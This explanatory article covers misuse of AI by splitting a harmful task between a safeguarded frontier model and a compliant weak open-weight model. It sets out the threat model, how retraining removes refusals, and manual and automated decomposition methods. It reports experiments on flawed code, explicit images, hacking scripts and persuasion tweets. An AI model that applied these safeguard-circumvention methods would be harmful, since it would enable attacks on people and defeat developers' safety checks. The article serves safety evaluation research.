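# Misuse by splitting tasks between closed frontier models and weak open models

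## Refusing frontier models, compliant weak models and how each is tested

A person can misuse AI models by splitting a harmful task between them. They give the parts that are difficult but look harmless to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the parts it would refuse to a less capable model without working safeguards. They then combine the answers. Researchers began testing this idea on language and image models in 2024. It matters for deciding whether a model is safe to release, because developers and outside evaluators mostly test models one at a time.

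A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. The ones that matter for this kind of misuse run on their developers' servers. Users send requests through an app or a programming interface, and the developer controls what comes back. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run privately and modify. The weak model in a split task is the less capable of the two models used, usually a small open-weight model that complies with harmful requests.

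### How a frontier model comes to refuse

A language model that has only learned to continue text will continue a harmful text as readily as any other. Developers train models to refuse at a later stage, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and further training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. If raters prefer a refusal to a set of instructions for a crime, the model learns to usually refuse such requests. Developers also look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give answers its safeguards should block, and train the model to handle those too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, likens this to cat and mouse, because a developer needs examples of a failure before it can train the model to avoid it. One project the report cites gathered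 over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

Even so, refusal training has improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a frontier model released in September 2026, reports a score of 0.998 out of 1 for safe answers to the most severe biology requests, up from 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The score for answering harmless biology questions fell from 0.989 to 0.978. Stricter refusals can block legitimate users, because students, doctors and security staff ask about the same subjects as criminals. A model trained to refuse everything that could conceivably help a criminal would turn away so many of these users that few people would pay for it.

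Separate input filters check requests before the model answers them, and output filters check answers before the user sees them. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs fast classifiers over every conversation to find those that touch on sensitive areas of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower model then compares the answer with a catalogue of threats and blocks what it rates as high-risk. In some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors patterns in the model's internal activity and can pause an answer partway through. These safeguards check mainly for harmful content in requests, answers or whole conversations. A sensible answer to an ordinary programming question contains none, even if the user intends to misuse it.

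### What happens to safeguards after a download

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that turn an input into an output. People often call models with public weights "open source", although most developers withhold the training data and code. Nobody can undo a release of weights. Bengio and colleagues point out that a hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, but anyone who already has the files can keep them or post them elsewhere.

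Filters are the first protection an open model loses, because they run on the developer's servers and a person who runs the model on a private machine can leave them out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes them as trivially easy to disable. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which deals with what open models can do once their safeguards are gone, states more generally that controls on inputs and outputs cannot restrain someone with direct access to the model.

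Training builds refusals into a model's weights, so a downloaded model still has them. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, which can remove the refusals. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), enough further training undoes any model's safeguards, so defences against tampering can at best make the work onerous. People have already disabled the safeguards of thousands of open-weight text models in this way. Researchers have had limited success so far in building models that resist it. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites work in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to reverse such defences.

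A would-be misuser does not need the skill to remove a model's safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, observe that a professional team can remove them and publish the modified model for ordinary users to download and run. But they add that the largest open-weight models take a great deal of computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so the concern is mainly that well-resourced groups will misuse them. Small models can be run and retrained without such resources, which is one reason to expect misusers to choose them as the weak model.

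The most durable protection at present is to keep hazardous material out of the training data, which leaves less dangerous knowledge for anyone to unlock. Bengio and colleagues report that this can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences that developers add afterwards. However, Tse and colleagues note that filtering the data restricts what a model knows but does not stop it from using dangerous information that somebody feeds in. This limit matters here because splitting a task involves giving a weak model material that it could not have produced itself.

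What counts as "weak" also changes over time. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the lead of the best closed models over the best open ones at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* put it at only several months. The weak model in a pair today may be able to do what a frontier model did not long ago.

### Two questions about one model

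In an individual risk assessment, evaluators judge how dangerous a model is by testing it without other models. They ask what the model could do for an adversary if it had no safeguards, and how well its actual safeguards work.

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI first measures a model's capabilities against thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. It may release a model that reaches the "High" threshold for biology or cybersecurity to the public only if it judges that safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, calls the risk that remains after safeguards "residual risk".

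A model can therefore pass either because it is too weak to pose severe risks or because it is dangerous but well guarded. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it wrote that its models could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards. Frontier models have since come to rely on safeguards to pass. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 assumes, as a precaution, that the underlying model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic still rates the catastrophic risk from this as low, though not negligible, because of its filters, access controls and other protections. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as High for biology and chemistry and as Critical, the level above, for cybersecurity. It released the model with what it describes as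 its strongest safeguards yet.

Safeguards make it harder to measure what a model can do, because a refusal in a capability test looks like a wrong answer. On 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent, below OpenAI's expert baseline of 80 percent. Counting every refusal or evasive answer as correct raises the score to 90 percent. The model's actual ability lies somewhere between those scores, so it could be above or below the baseline. Evaluators can reduce this uncertainty by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which is meant not to refuse. Anthropic gave an earlier helpful-only version to most of the people in its biology and chemistry exercises, and found that even this version occasionally refused.

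Such exercises try to measure uplift, the increase in an adversary's success over what the adversary could achieve without the model. Anthropic's experts rated uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that a world-leading expert might offer). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills knowledge gaps in neighbouring fields. Measured uplift depends a good deal on which other tools the adversary is assumed to have. OpenAI defines its High threshold for biology by how much a model helps a novice relative to the tools available in 2021, so the baseline excludes today's downloadable models, which did not exist then.

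The corresponding idea for a release is marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible. The idea is prominent in debates about open weights. Tse and colleagues argue that a model adds little risk if it only offers what people can already get cheaply, and they recommend only light measures, such as simplified evaluation, for releases well below the frontier. Bengio and colleagues describe judging releases by marginal risk as one option and warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases.

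Safeguards matter much less when testing an open-weight model, because nobody can count on them surviving modification. Tse and colleagues would therefore judge a closed model as its developer deploys it, and an open one by the most that a well-resourced person could extract from it after modifying it. OpenAI ran a test of this sort in 2025 on its open-weight gpt-oss models. It retrained them adversarially and, according to Bengio and colleagues, reported that the results did not reach its high capability thresholds. The models passed because their capabilities were limited, and their refusals did not count toward the result.

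### Why testing models separately looked sufficient

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) explains the reasoning behind these practices before disputing it. According to this reasoning, complex harmful tasks require the ability of a frontier model, but frontier models refuse them. The models that comply, because their refusal training is limited or has been removed, lack the ability. A person would therefore fail at the task with any one of these models, so releasing each of them would be safe.

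This argument works for any single model if the tests are accurate. A harmful task needs both ability and compliance, and each model has only one of the two. But even if no model will do the task by itself, it doesn't follow that nobody can get it done with models, unless one model has to do the whole task.

A harmless example with people in place of models illustrates the gap. A publisher wants advertising copy that draws on a book in medieval French. The publisher knows one person who reads medieval French but refuses on principle to write advertisements, and another who will advertise anything but reads only English. If the publisher gives each of them the whole job, both fail. But the publisher can ask the first for a translation, which that person doesn't object to making, and give it to the second to write the copy.

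The test was whether one person can and will do every part of the job. The publisher only needs, for each part, someone who can and will do it, which is a much easier condition to meet. That is enough only when the job can be split into parts that somebody can put back together, and many jobs cannot. When a job can be split this way, the fact that each person failed the test alone is weak evidence of what they can do together.

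The assumption that each model is used alone affects the two assessments at different points. Helpful-only testing of the frontier model does detect the danger, because it measures performance on harmful tasks without refusals. The developer then discounts that danger because of the safeguards, and tests those largely by trying to obtain answers the model should refuse. Someone who sends the model only the harmless parts of a task never requests such an answer. For the weak model, the assumption matters earlier, when evaluators measure capability. Even a worst-case test after hostile retraining will understate what the model can contribute unless the evaluators also give it a frontier model's answers.

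Developers have given some thought to combined use. The cybersecurity threat model for GPT-6 Astra includes users who combine "individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into a harmful workflow, and OpenAI states that it assesses risk for whole operations. But work done on a downloaded model does not pass through OpenAI's servers, so the company can see little of a split task beyond its own model's share.

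The main source for the contrary claim is a paper by Jones and colleagues, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They argue that two models that each pass an individual risk assessment may be unsafe when used together, even if the frontier model's safeguards work perfectly and it never produces a harmful output. They support this with experiments on pairs of real models.

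## How a harmful task is split between two models

Jones and colleagues describe the idea as a threat model, which specifies an adversary's goal and means. The adversary has a set of models, M, and wants an output with some harmful property. A test, r, returns 1 if an output has the property and 0 if it doesn't. In each round, the adversary reads the transcript so far, chooses a model m from M and writes a prompt x for it. The model returns an output, o = m(x), and the transcript records the model, prompt and output. The adversary wins as soon as r(o) = 1 and loses after N rounds without success.

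The adversary is a function a(M, τ, r) = (x, m) that takes what is known so far, including the transcript τ, and returns the next prompt x and the model m that will get it. "Adversary" therefore means a strategy, which can be as simple as two fixed steps or as flexible as a person who reads every answer and changes plans.

The adversary is assumed to know how to test whether a solution is correct. This is realistic for a computer program, since anyone can run it and see whether it works. It is less realistic for a laboratory procedure, where an amateur may be unable to tell a good answer from a plausible bad one.

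If M contains only one model, or several copies of it, the game describes the case developers already test for. Jones and colleagues accordingly call a model safe for a given harmful task when it can't accomplish that task by itself. They rejected a definition on which a safe model always refuses to produce harmful outputs, because a simple spell-checker that returns harmful text would then count as unsafe, while a frontier model could count as safe even if it made today's open-weight models far more dangerous.

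### Why the adversary must be bounded

A person who can already write the harmful output could paste it into a prompt and ask a model to copy it. This would technically meet the definition of misuse and count as a success in the test, though the model contributed nothing. Jones and colleagues therefore assume an adversary who can't produce the output unaided, and they describe two situations where this holds.

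One case is automation, where someone who wants hundreds of different programs has to fix a strategy in advance and let it run, without writing each program by hand. The other case is when models can do things that no person can. The researchers' experiments mainly concern automation, although they think people would find some of the tasks hard to do alone.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, impose the limit differently, by having a weak model do all of the adversary's reasoning. The weak model divides a question into smaller ones and composes the final answer from the frontier model's replies. They chose questions on which the weak model does no better than guessing, so the adversary starts without the answers. They suggest that a weak model without safeguards can also serve as a cheap, imperfect substitute for a person who lacks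 expertise.

It is hard to say how well tests that use a small model in place of a person predict what real people would manage. Someone with a little training would probably divide a task better than a small model does, which would make the pair of models more effective. But that person would also get further without the frontier model, so more skill could raise or lower the uplift.

### Hard or easy, flagged or not

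Suppose the adversary has one frontier model and one weak model. Which of them can do a given subtask depends on whether the subtask is hard and whether it is flagged. A subtask is hard if the weak model usually fails at it, and flagged if a safeguarded model would refuse it when it is presented alone.

| | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | Either model | Weak model |
| **Hard** | Frontier model | Neither model |

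The frontier model refuses some harmful tasks that are too hard for the weak model. Dividing such a task helps if the hard subtasks are ones the frontier model will accept and the objectionable subtasks are easy enough for the weak model. A division fails if any necessary subtask is both too hard for the weak model and refused by the frontier model, because neither will complete it.

Someone also has to divide the task and join the answers. Both steps are normally flagged because they require knowing the goal, so they have to be easy enough for the person or the weak model to do. Harmless uses of two models don't face this restriction. In *Minions* (2025), researchers from Stanford and elsewhere paired a small model on the user's device with a frontier model in the cloud to save money. When the two simply exchanged messages, the small model struggled to follow instructions with several steps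 and to reason over long documents. Having the frontier model break the work into easier pieces for the small one worked better, recovering 97.9 percent of the frontier model's performance. A person with a harmful aim can't hand over the planning this way without revealing the aim.

Some tasks divide cleanly into completing something and then making a small, objectionable change to it. Jones and colleagues use the example of code with a deliberate security flaw. Writing a working program is hard but harmless, while adding a flaw to it is easier and gets flagged. Explicit images divide similarly, into composing a realistic scene and then editing it.

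A crossword is a harmless task that doesn't divide like this. Suppose the grid must have a certain long word across the middle, the frontier model refuses to write that word, and the weak model is bad at filling grids. The person could ask the frontier model for a grid with a different word in that place and then swap the words, but that would break the entries that cross it. Telling the frontier model which letters the crossing entries must contain would reveal the word. Asking for each crossing entry separately avoids this, but then somebody has to fit the entries together, which is the hard part of making a crossword.

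AI planning researchers knew long before language models that the subtasks of a divided task can affect one another. *Lifeworld Analysis* describes how Sussman, studying block-stacking tasks in 1975, classified several of these "subgoal interactions". A split between two models can work only if no subtask is both hard and flagged, but it can still fail if the finished pieces don't fit together.

It is unclear how many harmful tasks divide cleanly. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) warn in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that existing safety tests may include tasks that don't, either because the pieces still reveal the purpose or because no real adversary would divide them that way. They built 253 tasks for AI agents, which are models that can act through tools such as databases and messaging services. Each task had to be harmful as a whole and require several dependent steps that were harmless when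 seen alone. It also had to be too difficult for a weak model without safeguards, since otherwise nobody would need to divide it.

To design tasks that could be split this way, Kothamasu and colleagues started from 335 neutral actions, such as adding rows to a database. Some of these became objectionable once the instruction named a particular file or value. For example, a filter readily blocks an instruction to add a backdated row to an audit log, because that is falsifying evidence. The researchers therefore needed a separate stage to turn each task into harmless-looking subtasks. Three safety classifiers each rated around 97 percent of these subtasks as harmless. This shows that tasks that can be split this way exist in several categories of harm, but it is little evidence of how common they are, because the researchers selected for them.

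Privacy research makes the same distinction. People sometimes use a small local model to remove private details from a question before sending it to a larger remote model. *Need to Know* (2026) sorts the sensitive details in its test set by whether the task needs them. A patient asking whether two drugs interact can leave out their name and address but has to name the drugs. A detail that is both sensitive and essential corresponds to a subtask that is both flagged and hard.

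Both labels depend on which models are used. As weak models improve, a task can become divisible without any change in the frontier model. The flagged label is also less clear-cut than it appears in the table. Brown and colleagues had a weak model write subtasks that were supposed to look harmless, and OpenAI's GPT-5 still answered only 48 percent of them.

### Two ways of dividing the work

In what Jones and colleagues call manual decomposition, a person works out how to divide a type of task between the two models. The frontier model produces the complicated, harmless part, and the weak model adapts it to the harmful purpose. This takes two requests, and the person can reuse the same division for every task of that type.

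Automated decomposition is for tasks with no obvious division. The weak model reads the original task and proposes three related, harmless tasks, and the frontier model solves each one. The weak model then attempts the original task with the three solutions in its prompt. The process takes five requests in all. The solved tasks serve as worked examples, not as parts of the original task, and their solutions need not appear in the final output. The weak model's parameters do not change.

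A weak model might be unable to write a program that sorts library records by author, then year, then title. It might instead propose related problems for a strong model to solve, such as sorting a list of numbers, sorting names alphabetically, and sorting exam results by class and then by mark. The solutions would contain most of the techniques the weak model needs, though it would still have to combine them.

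The last step in automated decomposition is the original task, which is still flagged and which the weak model could not do alone. The method works only if the frontier model's solutions to related tasks, used as examples, make the original task easy enough for the weak model, so difficulty has to be judged with that help included. The related tasks must be similar enough to the original for their solutions to help, but the frontier model may refuse tasks that are too similar.

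A method from privacy research is similar but more dependable. As *ReCast* (2026) describes it, Zhang and colleagues change the topic and numbers of a word problem and send the altered version to a remote model. The remote model returns a program, which they use locally to recover the original answer. This works when the altered problem keeps the structure of the original. In automated decomposition, the weak model has to judge which parts of the solutions apply to the original task, because nothing guarantees that they will.

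Splitting work between a strong remote model and a weaker local one is an ordinary technique. *PAPILLON* (2024) framed the handling of private questions as a problem of combining a trusted but weaker model with a stronger, untrusted one. With a small open-weight model as the local partner, the system maintained answer quality on 85.5 percent of questions while leaking 7.5 percent of the private information, according to *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026). These results concern hiding personal details rather than misuse, but they show that a small model can both prepare the request and adapt the answer.

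Jones and colleagues consider their two patterns simple, and expect an adversary to do better with a weak model that queries the frontier model repeatedly and adjusts to each answer. Both patterns combine the models during the task, whereas Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, train the weak model on the frontier model's answers beforehand.

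### A sorting program with a forbidden word

A small calculation shows why splitting a task helps. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list correctly and has a particular word in its comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. The strong model refuses to write the word, while the weak model will write it but is bad at programming.

Suppose the strong model writes correct sorting code 90 percent of the time and the weak model 5 percent. Given a program, the weak model inserts the word without breaking the code 80 percent of the time. The chance of success is the product of the rates for the two steps.

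| Writes the code | Adds the word | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | Weak model | 0.05 × 0.80 = 4% |
| Strong model | Strong model | 0.90 × 0 = 0% |
| Strong model | Weak model | 0.90 × 0.80 = 72% |

The strong model raises the success rate by 68 percentage points without ever writing the word.

Multiplying the two success rates assumes that the steps are independent, so that the 80 percent holds no matter which model wrote the program or how the writing went. The calculation needs the rate at which the weak model can edit a correct program by the strong model. If the 80 percent comes from tests on the weak model's own short programs, it may be too high for longer and more intricate ones. If the rate fell to 50 percent, the pair would succeed 45 percent of the time. In an extreme case of this problem, Jones and colleagues left the Llama 2 models out of one experiment because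 the frontier models' solutions were too long to fit in the Llama 2 models' prompts.

Failures can also cluster, for instance if the lists that are hardest to sort also lead to the programs that are hardest to edit. That matters less here, because the pair must succeed between 70 and 80 percent of the time as long as 90 and 80 percent are the right averages for the strong model's programs. The rate is 70 percent if the two kinds of failure never coincide, and 80 percent if the weak model's edit fails every time the strong model's code is wrong.

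Dividing a harmful task into more subtasks can make each one look more innocent, but it also creates more places where something can go wrong. If ten independent steps each succeed 90 percent of the time, all ten will succeed only about 35 percent of the time.

Retries help the adversary, which is why the threat model needs a limit on rounds. A sorting program is easy to test, so a person could keep asking the weak model until a program worked. At 4 percent per attempt, 32 independent attempts would give the weak model alone a slightly better chance than the pair has in one. If attempts take little effort and are easy to check, the strong model therefore adds less than it appears to from the table. But repeated attempts are seldom independent, because a model that misinterprets a problem once is likely to misinterpret it again. Retrying also does little for someone who can't recognise a correct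 answer.

### Jailbreaks and other ways of dividing requests

A jailbreak works only if the frontier model's safeguards fail. Splitting a task can work even when they hold, because the frontier model gives only answers that would be acceptable if anyone else had asked for them. A perfect defence against jailbreaks would not change the pair's 72 percent, since the calculation already assumes that the frontier model never writes the word.

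Jailbreaks might still be more effective in practice than combining models. Jones and colleagues did not exhaustively try to jailbreak their frontier models, and they accept that better jailbreaks could have outperformed combined models on some of their tasks. They argue that an adversary of fixed ability could still misuse combinations after jailbreaks had become difficult or impossible. The two methods can also overlap. Brown and colleagues tried jailbreaks on subtasks that a model had refused, at which point the attack again depends on the safeguards failing.

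Single-model decomposition also divides a task but gives every subtask to the same model. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a version called "mosaic prompts", in which a user collects permitted answers in separate contexts and combines them into something the model would not have been permitted to write. Every piece has to get past the safeguards, and the user has to know how the pieces fit together, although Glukhov and colleagues add that the model might supply this structure too. A weak model that complies with harmful requests loosens both requirements, because it can handle the pieces the safeguards would block and combine the results.

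Jones and colleagues use single-model decomposition as a comparison, to check whether any gain comes from combining models or just from working in steps. The sorting example includes the same comparison, where the weak model works alone in two steps and succeeds only 4 percent of the time. Brown and colleagues found that dividing questions lowered accuracy when the frontier model was willing to answer them directly. Dividing a question therefore helps the adversary when the model would refuse the direct question, but it does not generally improve answers.

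A user can also spread a harmful request over the turns of one conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define this as a series of requests to one agent that together accomplish a harmful aim, although no single request does. The agent carries out every part, and the record contains the whole series. Even without a second model, the way the parts are delivered affects the success rate. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, gave the same subtasks to nine models, and average success was 18.7 percent in a single prompt, 26 percent in one conversation and 37.4 percent in separate sessions.

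When a second model does the flagged parts, the definition that Pramod and colleagues use no longer fits the frontier developer's records, because the requests in those records may not add up to the harmful aim. In the sorting example, the frontier developer would find one request for a program that sorts a list.

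## The first experiments on combined models

Jones and colleagues ran their experiments in April and May 2024 on four kinds of harmful output: code with a deliberate security flaw, explicit images, hacking scripts, and tweets meant to turn particular people against a politician. The frontier models were Anthropic's three Claude 3 models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from least to most capable) for text and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 for images. The weak models, all free to download, were three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, two models from Mistral AI, and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5.

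The researchers compared each pair with its members working alone, in two ways. In the single-shot test, a model gets the whole harmful task in one request. In single-model decomposition, one model works through the task in steps. The second comparison matters more because a weak model may do better in steps even without a partner, for instance by refusing less often when it only has to edit something.

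The table gives the main results as percentages of attempts that succeeded. None of the frontier models in it scored above 2 percent alone.

| Task | Pair | Weak model, one request | Weak model, in steps | Pair's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code | Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus | 2.0 | 3.3 | 42.7 |
| Flawed code | Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 24.3 | 17.0 | 49.7 |
| Images, ordinary activities | Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 3 | 1 | 4 | 14 |
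| Images, unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 3 | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| Images, yoga | Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 3 | 0 | 12 | 54 |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus | 10.8 | 8.5 | 21.5 |
| Tweets, one target | Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 47.3 | 68.0 | 71.7 |
| Tweets, two targets | Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 17.7 | 25.3 | 33.7 |

In a summary for general readers, Jones and colleagues write that combinations sometimes beat single models by a factor of ten. Two rows show a gain that large: Llama 2 70B on code and the images in unrealistic settings. In the other rows, the pair's score ranges from barely above the better of the weak model's scores to four and a half times that score.

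### Code with a deliberate flaw

Claude 3 Opus wrote 100 programming problems at the level of an advanced class and listed three security flaws that a programmer should avoid in each, which made 300 cases. The frontier model wrote a program without being told about the flaw, and the weak model then edited the program to add it. GPT-4 judged whether each resulting program would work as written and whether it had the flaw. An attempt succeeded only if both were true.

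The researchers tried all 15 pairings of five weak models with three Claude models. Llama 2 70B gained the most. It almost never succeeded alone, but succeeded in 42.7 percent of cases when it edited programs written by Opus. Mistral 7B's single-shot score doubled when it was paired with Opus. Mistral's score had fallen when it worked in steps alone, so the improvement came from Opus's programs, not from dividing the task.

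Mistral 7B succeeded in about a quarter of the cases with a single request, so it was hardly safe in the everyday sense, but the researchers define safety separately for each task. The pair scored 25 points higher than Mistral, so in at least a quarter of all cases the pair succeeded where Mistral had failed in one request.

Refusal counts help explain why each model failed alone. Jones and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal unless it began like a Python program. Sonnet and Opus refused all 300 cases, and Haiku refused at least 92 percent in every setup. The two Mistral AI models rarely refused, so they failed because they lacked the ability.

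Llama 2 70B had both problems at first. It refused 46.3 percent of single requests, but only 3 percent when it was editing a program it had written itself. Even so, its success rate rose only from 2.0 to 3.3 percent. With the refusals nearly gone, it still lacked a good program to edit, which Claude could provide. This is the paper's clearest evidence for its proposed mechanism.

The refusal count is crude because it includes responses that give a sentence of explanation before a working program, and excludes programs that leave out the flaw. The paper also labels these counts as results of the hacking experiment, but its text and list of models show that they come from this one.

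The researchers report no score for the frontier models' programs before the weak model edited them. Claude may have introduced security flaws by accident, as programmers often do. If GPT-4 would have found the specified flaw in some of the unedited programs, the weak model's edit was unnecessary in those cases, and the table overstates how much the second step achieved.

### Explicit images

ChatGPT wrote three sets of 100 captions. One set described adults in ordinary activities, another described adults in unrealistic settings such as outer space, and the third described adults doing yoga on a beach. DALL-E 3 made a harmless picture from each caption, and a version of Stable Diffusion built for editing then made it explicit. A result counted as a success only if the image was high-quality, showed the right activity and was explicit.

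Together, the two models succeeded on 14, 30 and 54 percent of the three sets. Stable Diffusion alone reached at best 4, 2 and 12 percent. It tended to produce unrealistic pictures and ignore parts of the caption, but it could alter a good picture without spoiling it. DALL-E 3 has no score for working in steps because OpenAI did not offer editing with it at the time.

In two of the sets, the researchers had also added details to the harmless captions that would make the later edit easier. The set without such details scored lowest, although the sets differ in other ways too. A harmless request can thus be tailored to its later use without giving the frontier model a reason to refuse it.

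This was the only experiment in which people judged the results. Because of the pictures' content, the researchers labelled them themselves, in shuffled order and without being told which method had produced each one. Using human judges removes the concern about using a language model as judge. But DALL-E 3's pictures were so much better than Stable Diffusion's that a judge could often have guessed the method.

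### Hacking scripts

Claude 3 Opus also wrote the 130 hacking tasks, each calling for a single script. These tasks can't be divided in an obvious way, so the researchers used automated decomposition, in which the weak model receives the frontier model's solutions to related harmless tasks as examples. GPT-4 judged whether each script was correct.

Mixtral 8x7B, the larger of the two Mistral AI models, solved 10.8 percent of the tasks alone and 21.5 percent with Opus. Jones and colleagues give margins of error of 2.7 and 3.6 points (one standard deviation each way), so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain. Mistral 7B solved 2.3 percent alone and at most 6.2 percent with a partner. Even the best pair failed at nearly four tasks in five, a much weaker result than for code, where a person had decided beforehand how to divide the tasks.

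The researchers also tested each Claude model in the weak model's role. Sonnet and Opus still refused at least 96 percent of the tasks. Haiku refused 85.4 percent in the single-shot test but only 55.4 percent after working through related harmless tasks by itself, and its success rate rose from 3.8 to 10.8 percent.

The solved examples seem only to have made Haiku more willing to hack, since it did not get better at it. About a quarter of its scripts worked both times, 5 of 19 in the single-shot test and 14 of 58 after the related tasks. Without the single-model comparison, the researchers might have credited the whole improvement to a partner model. Replacing Haiku's own solutions with Opus's raised its score only to 13.1 percent, an increase that could be due to chance. Mixtral almost never refused in the first place, so greater willingness can't explain its gain.

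Haiku could also serve as the frontier model, and with its help Mixtral scored 17.7 percent. Jones and colleagues conclude from this that developers should test a model in combination with both stronger and weaker models, because the same model may be the capable one in one pair and the compliant one in another.

### Tweets for simulated targets

In the last experiment, the models read a person's past tweets and wrote three new ones meant to engage that person and lower their opinion of a given politician. The researchers tested 100 combinations of one target and one politician, and 100 more in which the same tweets had to work on two people at once. GPT-4 simulated the targets by reading their histories and predicting whether each tweet would have the intended effect.

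Jones and colleagues write that the benefit of combining models grew from 5 percent with one target to 33 percent with two. These are relative improvements over Mistral 7B working in steps. With one target, Mistral 7B scored 68.0 percent and the pair scored 71.7, a gain of 3.7 percentage points. With two targets, the scores were 25.3 and 33.7 percent, a gain of 8.4 points.

With one target, most of the improvement came from Mistral first solving related tasks itself, which raised its score from 47.3 to 68.0 percent. Opus's help added another 3.7 points, which is within the range of chance. With two targets, the same method added 7.6 points and Opus's help another 8.4. The researchers suggest that combining models matters more for harder tasks. The figures fit that idea, but they cover only two levels of difficulty and one pair of models. The prompts often ran to tens of thousands of tokens,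 the pieces of text that models process, and usage limits meant that testing even one frontier model took days.

### Do better models make more dangerous pairs?

Jones and colleagues conclude from the code and hacking results that the risk from combined models will grow as both frontier and weak models improve. The full results for code support this better for frontier models than for weak ones. The last column shows how often the weak model refused to edit Opus's programs.

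| Weak model | With Haiku | With Sonnet | With Opus | Refusals with Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 45.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.3 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 83.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 39.0 | 39.3 | 42.7 | 1.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.0 | 40.0 | 49.7 | 0.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.3 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 0.0 |

Opus was the best partner for four of the five weak models on code and for one of the two on hacking scripts. In the other two cases, its score was within the margin of error of the best score. Sonnet was no better a partner than Haiku overall, with a higher score in three of the seven comparisons and a lower score in four.

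The choice of Claude model also mattered much less than having one at all. Haiku's programs raised Llama 2 70B from 3.3 to 39.0 percent, and using Opus's programs instead added less than four points. If Anthropic had released only Haiku, a person using Llama 2 70B would have lost little.

A larger weak model didn't always give better results. Llama 2 13B did worse than Llama 2 7B with every partner. Jones and colleagues point to its refusals, which account for most of the gap. Across the three Claude partners, Llama 2 13B succeeded in 23 of the 144 cases where it gave an answer (16 percent), and Llama 2 7B in 87 of 481 (18 percent), so the two models were about equal when refusals are excluded.

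When given Opus's programs to edit, Mixtral succeeded 31.3 percent of the time and the smaller Mistral 7B 49.7 percent. Refusals can't explain Mixtral's lower score. The two models were within a percentage point of each other when writing flawed code alone, and Mixtral was clearly better at hacking scripts, both alone and with every partner. The researchers count Mixtral among their most capable weak models and don't say why it did worse here.

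A weak model's score on its own is a poor guide to what it can do with a frontier model's output. Editing an existing program is a different skill from writing one, and an evaluator who had tested the two models separately on the code task would have rated them equally dangerous. A better weak model probably makes a more dangerous pair in general, as Llama 2 70B suggests, but these experiments cover too few models to show a steady trend.

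### How far to trust the numbers

Language models wrote the tasks in three of the experiments. Jones and colleagues say that they found no existing sets of tasks for the harms they were studying, and that generating their own let them adjust the difficulty. They concede that the tasks vary a little less than human-written ones would, but argue that the tasks were not nearly all alike, because models would then tend to pass or fail all of them, and most scores fell well between those extremes.

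That answer addresses variety but not realism. Nobody knows how closely the 130 hacking tasks resemble what criminals want. Claude 3 Opus also wrote the programming problems that the Claude models then solved, and a model may tend to write problems it handles well. This could favour the pairs, because only they used Claude's programs. However, the researchers chose Claude 3 Opus to write the problems because its problems were much harder than those by other models they tried.

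The margins of error for code are probably also too narrow, because the 300 cases come from only 100 programming problems, and the three cases that share a problem tend to succeed or fail together. A jump from 3 to 43 percent is too large to be in doubt for this reason, but differences of a few points, including many of those between the Claude models, are harder to interpret.

Using GPT-4 as the judge is a more serious limitation. The code experiment alone produced 12,000 outputs, and the researchers considered it too expensive to have experts label them. They cite another team that spent $200,000 on about 3,500 technical multiple-choice questions. They also admit that some of them struggled to tell whether a program was correct without a language model's help.

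They argue that a judge who is merely inaccurate would be equally inaccurate about pairs and single models, so the comparison would still hold. This is right for errors of this kind, which would even make the pairs' advantage look smaller than it is. If GPT-4 wrongly passed 10 percent of the failures and wrongly failed 10 percent of the successes, a true gap of 50 points would appear as 40.

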